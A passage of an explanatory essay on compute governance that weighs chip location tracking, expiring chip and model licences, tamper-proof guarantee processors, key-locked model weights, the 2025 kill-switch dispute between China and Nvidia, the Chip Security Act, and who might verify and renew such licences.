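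The software costs honest customers nothing, but the checks around it take time. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told the trade magazine CRN that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He would still install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get chips, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Many buyers would probably do the same. Accepting tracking doesn't make a buyer more dependent on the supplier, as long as the software can't turn anything off.

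### Permission that runs out

An expiring licence adds the power to stop. It is another signed message, this time from the supplier to the chip:

licence = chip's number ‖ permitted work ‖ expiry date, with the issuer's signature

The chip checks the signature and the expiry date, and stops doing the permitted work once that date has passed. It needs either a clock that its owner can't turn back or a count of its own running hours. The issuer can cut off a buyer by not renewing the permission, without having to send a signal.

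How much a buyer loses when a licence lapses depends heavily on whether the licence covers a model or the chip itself. A supplier could build a licence for a model from techniques already on sale. The approved software would erase the weights after, say, 30 days unless a new key arrived, and if the buyer removed this timer, the software's hash would no longer match the approved one. If the licence lapsed, the buyer would lose the model but could load an open-weight one onto the same chips.

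A lapsed chip licence could leave the buyer unable to run any model, including the open-weight model it had kept in reserve, until it bought and installed other chips. The broader licence would also prevent more misuse, because it could stop people from running stolen or open weights on the licensed chips. A supplier worried only about its own model doesn't need that much control.

An expiring licence limits a buyer much as refuelling limits a reactor operator. Suppose a licence lasts for *L* days and the buyer renews it every *R* days. After a refusal, the buyer has between *L* − *R* and *L* days left:

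| What the buyer has | Time left after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 24-hour licence, renewed every 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours |
| 90-day licence, renewed every 30 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Reactor with a 12-month cycle and no spare fuel | 0 to 12 months |
| The same reactor with one reload in store | 12 to 24 months |

A 24-hour licence would stop a hacking campaign by the next day, but a day-long fault at the supplier could also cut off a hospital's access to the model. The 90-day licence would give both the hospital and the hackers at least two months to move to another model. A supplier might reasonably use short licences for its newest models with few filters and long ones for routine work. A buyer could also ask for several quarterly licences in advance, much as a reactor operator keeps a spare reload of fuel.

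Short licences also make mistakes more expensive. Suppose that each daily check wrongly fails a good chip once in 100,000 times, and that a model needs all of its 64 chips:

- 64 × 365 = 23,360 checks a year
- 1 − 0.99999²³³⁶⁰ = about a 21% chance of at least one false failure a year

Nobody would notice if a failed check only triggered another check, but if it stopped the model at once, one in five hospitals would lose its model at some point in the year despite doing nothing wrong.

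### A guard inside the enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose a much stronger version, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions would have to pass. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

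The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. It could prevent a model from running without its safeguards, block large computations without a current licence, or stop the chip if it couldn't confirm that the chip was near a trusted landmark. It could also require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever controlled the rules could shorten or lengthen that interval after delivery, which a fuel supplier can't do.

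The same hardware could also protect the buyer. A supplier could give another country irrevocable access to a model, which the country could use in private but couldn't copy, alter or strip of its safeguards. The country would not have to fear an order like the one in June. But the supplier would give up its power to stop misuse that got past the safeguards.

No such system exists yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. The cost is also uncertain. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use 5% and 10% of the chip's cost as examples and don't think even 10% would rule the system out. For a data centre with $1 billion worth of chips, that would be $50 million or $100 million.

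Somebody would also have to make sure that the factories didn't build in a weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one finished device in 1,000 for close examination. If an attacker had slipped in some compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

- with 1,000 compromised devices, 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 63%
- with one compromised device, 0.1%

The sampling would therefore be a fair defence against somebody who needed thousands of bad chips to train a forbidden model, but almost useless against a thief trying to extract the weights, who may need only one.

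Another approach puts the lock in the model instead of the chip. Wang and colleagues remove a small set of the model's most important weights and use them as the key. The model is useless until those weights are restored, after which it works normally. They tested the method on six image and language models. On a standard test of sorting pictures into 100 categories, the locked model's accuracy was 1.02%, about the same as guessing. With earlier locking methods, unauthorised users could still reach up to 87% accuracy after the owner had updated the model.

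These results come from small models. The largest standard version of BERT, one of the six designs, has about 340 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has roughly 8,000 times as many. The key is also a file, so a buyer that can read it once can keep it for ever, and the supplier would still have to release it only inside a protected area. The method is most useful as a second defence, in case somebody steals the locked weights but not the key.

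| Technique | Status in December 2026 | Can the supplier use it to stop the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing and attestation | On sale | Yes, by withholding the key to the weights |
| Location checks | In use through Nvidia's software | No |
| Expiring licence for a model | Possible with products on sale | Yes, for that model |
| Expiring licence for an AI chip | Proposal | Yes, for anything the licence covers |
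| Guarantee processor | Design | Yes, unless the rules make access irrevocable |
| Model that needs a key to function | Prototype on small models | Only until the buyer copies the key |

### The quarrel over kill switches

These controls caused political trouble before anyone had built the strict versions. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for Chinese data centres to comply with American export rules. The regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor that could shut the chip down remotely, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that such a backdoor existed, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported on 6 August.

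Nvidia had few ways to prove that its chips had no backdoor. A modern AI chip has billions of transistors, and a customer can't easily confirm that none of them does something secret. China's suspicion also suited its interest in getting companies to buy Chinese chips. But foreign buyers can worry about a backdoor without finding one, especially while American politicians are discussing whether to require something similar.

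Reber's reply also rejected the idea for the future. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that any built-in way to disable a chip would be a single weak point for hackers to attack. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a means of access for itself. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it damaged users' confidence.

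The Clipper Chip is a good precedent because people didn't want it even though the government's access was public knowledge. Petrie and colleagues would publish their whole design so that buyers could check it for hidden features. But if one issuer signed the licences for millions of chips, that issuer would still be a weak point. Somebody who stole its signing key could license every smuggled chip, and somebody who put it out of action for long enough could stop legitimate chips from working.

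Nvidia's objection is much weaker against location checks, because they can't disable anything. The company approves of monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to install, and it counted Fleet Intelligence as an example. But Nvidia will soon require foreign neoclouds to install such software as a condition of doing business. Some may have had little choice already. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

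### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measure for the first time on 3 December 2026.

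Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports to China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The measure isn't law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. On the day Scott agreed, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

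The Act may require less of the chips than its name suggests. An August 2025 text (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have made the Commerce Department require a mechanism for verifying location on each covered chip before export, starting within a year. A draft substitute, also from the House Rules Committee, would let Commerce also accept regular audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips. According to Faisal, the version now going into the defence bill would have Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which could perhaps be done with inspectors and paperwork.

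The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would make American chips and the systems that use them less secure. This is a fair concern about adding new software to millions of machines, but an audit wouldn't create the same risk.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's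 account, at least for approximate location.

Foreign governments disagree about whether they would gain. According to the text published by the U.S. Congress, the bill's sponsors expected tracking to let Washington relax other controls and approve larger shipments to partner countries. A Malaysian company might welcome the law if it got its chips sooner. Beijing objected in July to the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill, calling the American restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

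The reported terms of the Act would not let the United States switch off a chip. But Foster intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. If those licences expired, the bill would create the power to switch off chips that Nvidia rejected in 2025.

### Who should verify and renew?

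The supplier is the obvious choice to check a model's software, because it wrote the software and can react within minutes. But its government could stop it from renewing licences, as Lutnick's order would probably have done in June. A foreign customer with 90-day licences would not have noticed any interruption during those 18 days.

A government's intelligence agencies may know what a buyer is really doing, which attestation alone can't reveal. A government also has other business with the buyer, which it could link to renewal. The US President tried to link Saudi Arabia's nuclear agreement to the recognition of Israel, and quarterly renewal would give a government four chances a year to make such a link.

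Aarne and Petrie think rival powers would eventually need an international body to set the hardware standard, oversee the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would look for cheating, as they do with nuclear weapons. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) calls for a similar institution, modelled loosely on the IAEA, for the sake of countries that can't train leading models. Those countries could keep using open weights, and checks on the chips would limit the danger. Such a body would be slow to build, and older chips would remain outside the system for years.

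Governments that distrust one another's chips would also have to trust it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. This is a good defence against a hidden backdoor, but it exposes the buyer to a cut-off by two blocs instead of one, because either could stop the device by making its own processor disagree.

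Verification and renewal can be handled by different bodies. The IAEA inspects reactors, but it doesn't decide whether each one gets its next load of fuel. An international body could check the chips in the same way, and the licences could renew automatically as long as the results were good. The supplier would need the agreement of others to refuse a renewal for any other reason.

Under Petrie and colleagues' design, a group of states could control the rules. Suppose five parties can sign a renewal of the buyer's permission: the supplier, its government, the buyer's government and two neutral countries. If all five have to sign, any one of them can cut the buyer off by refusing. If three signatures are enough, the supplier and its government can cut the buyer off only by persuading one of the other three to refuse as well.

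Washington would be unlikely to accept that for a new model with few filters, but it might accept it for an older model in a hospital, where a wrongful cut-off could do more harm than the misuse it prevented. Aarne and Petrie also propose basic rules that would stay in force if the parties couldn't agree on new ones. If those rules covered the hospital's model, it would keep running during the dispute.
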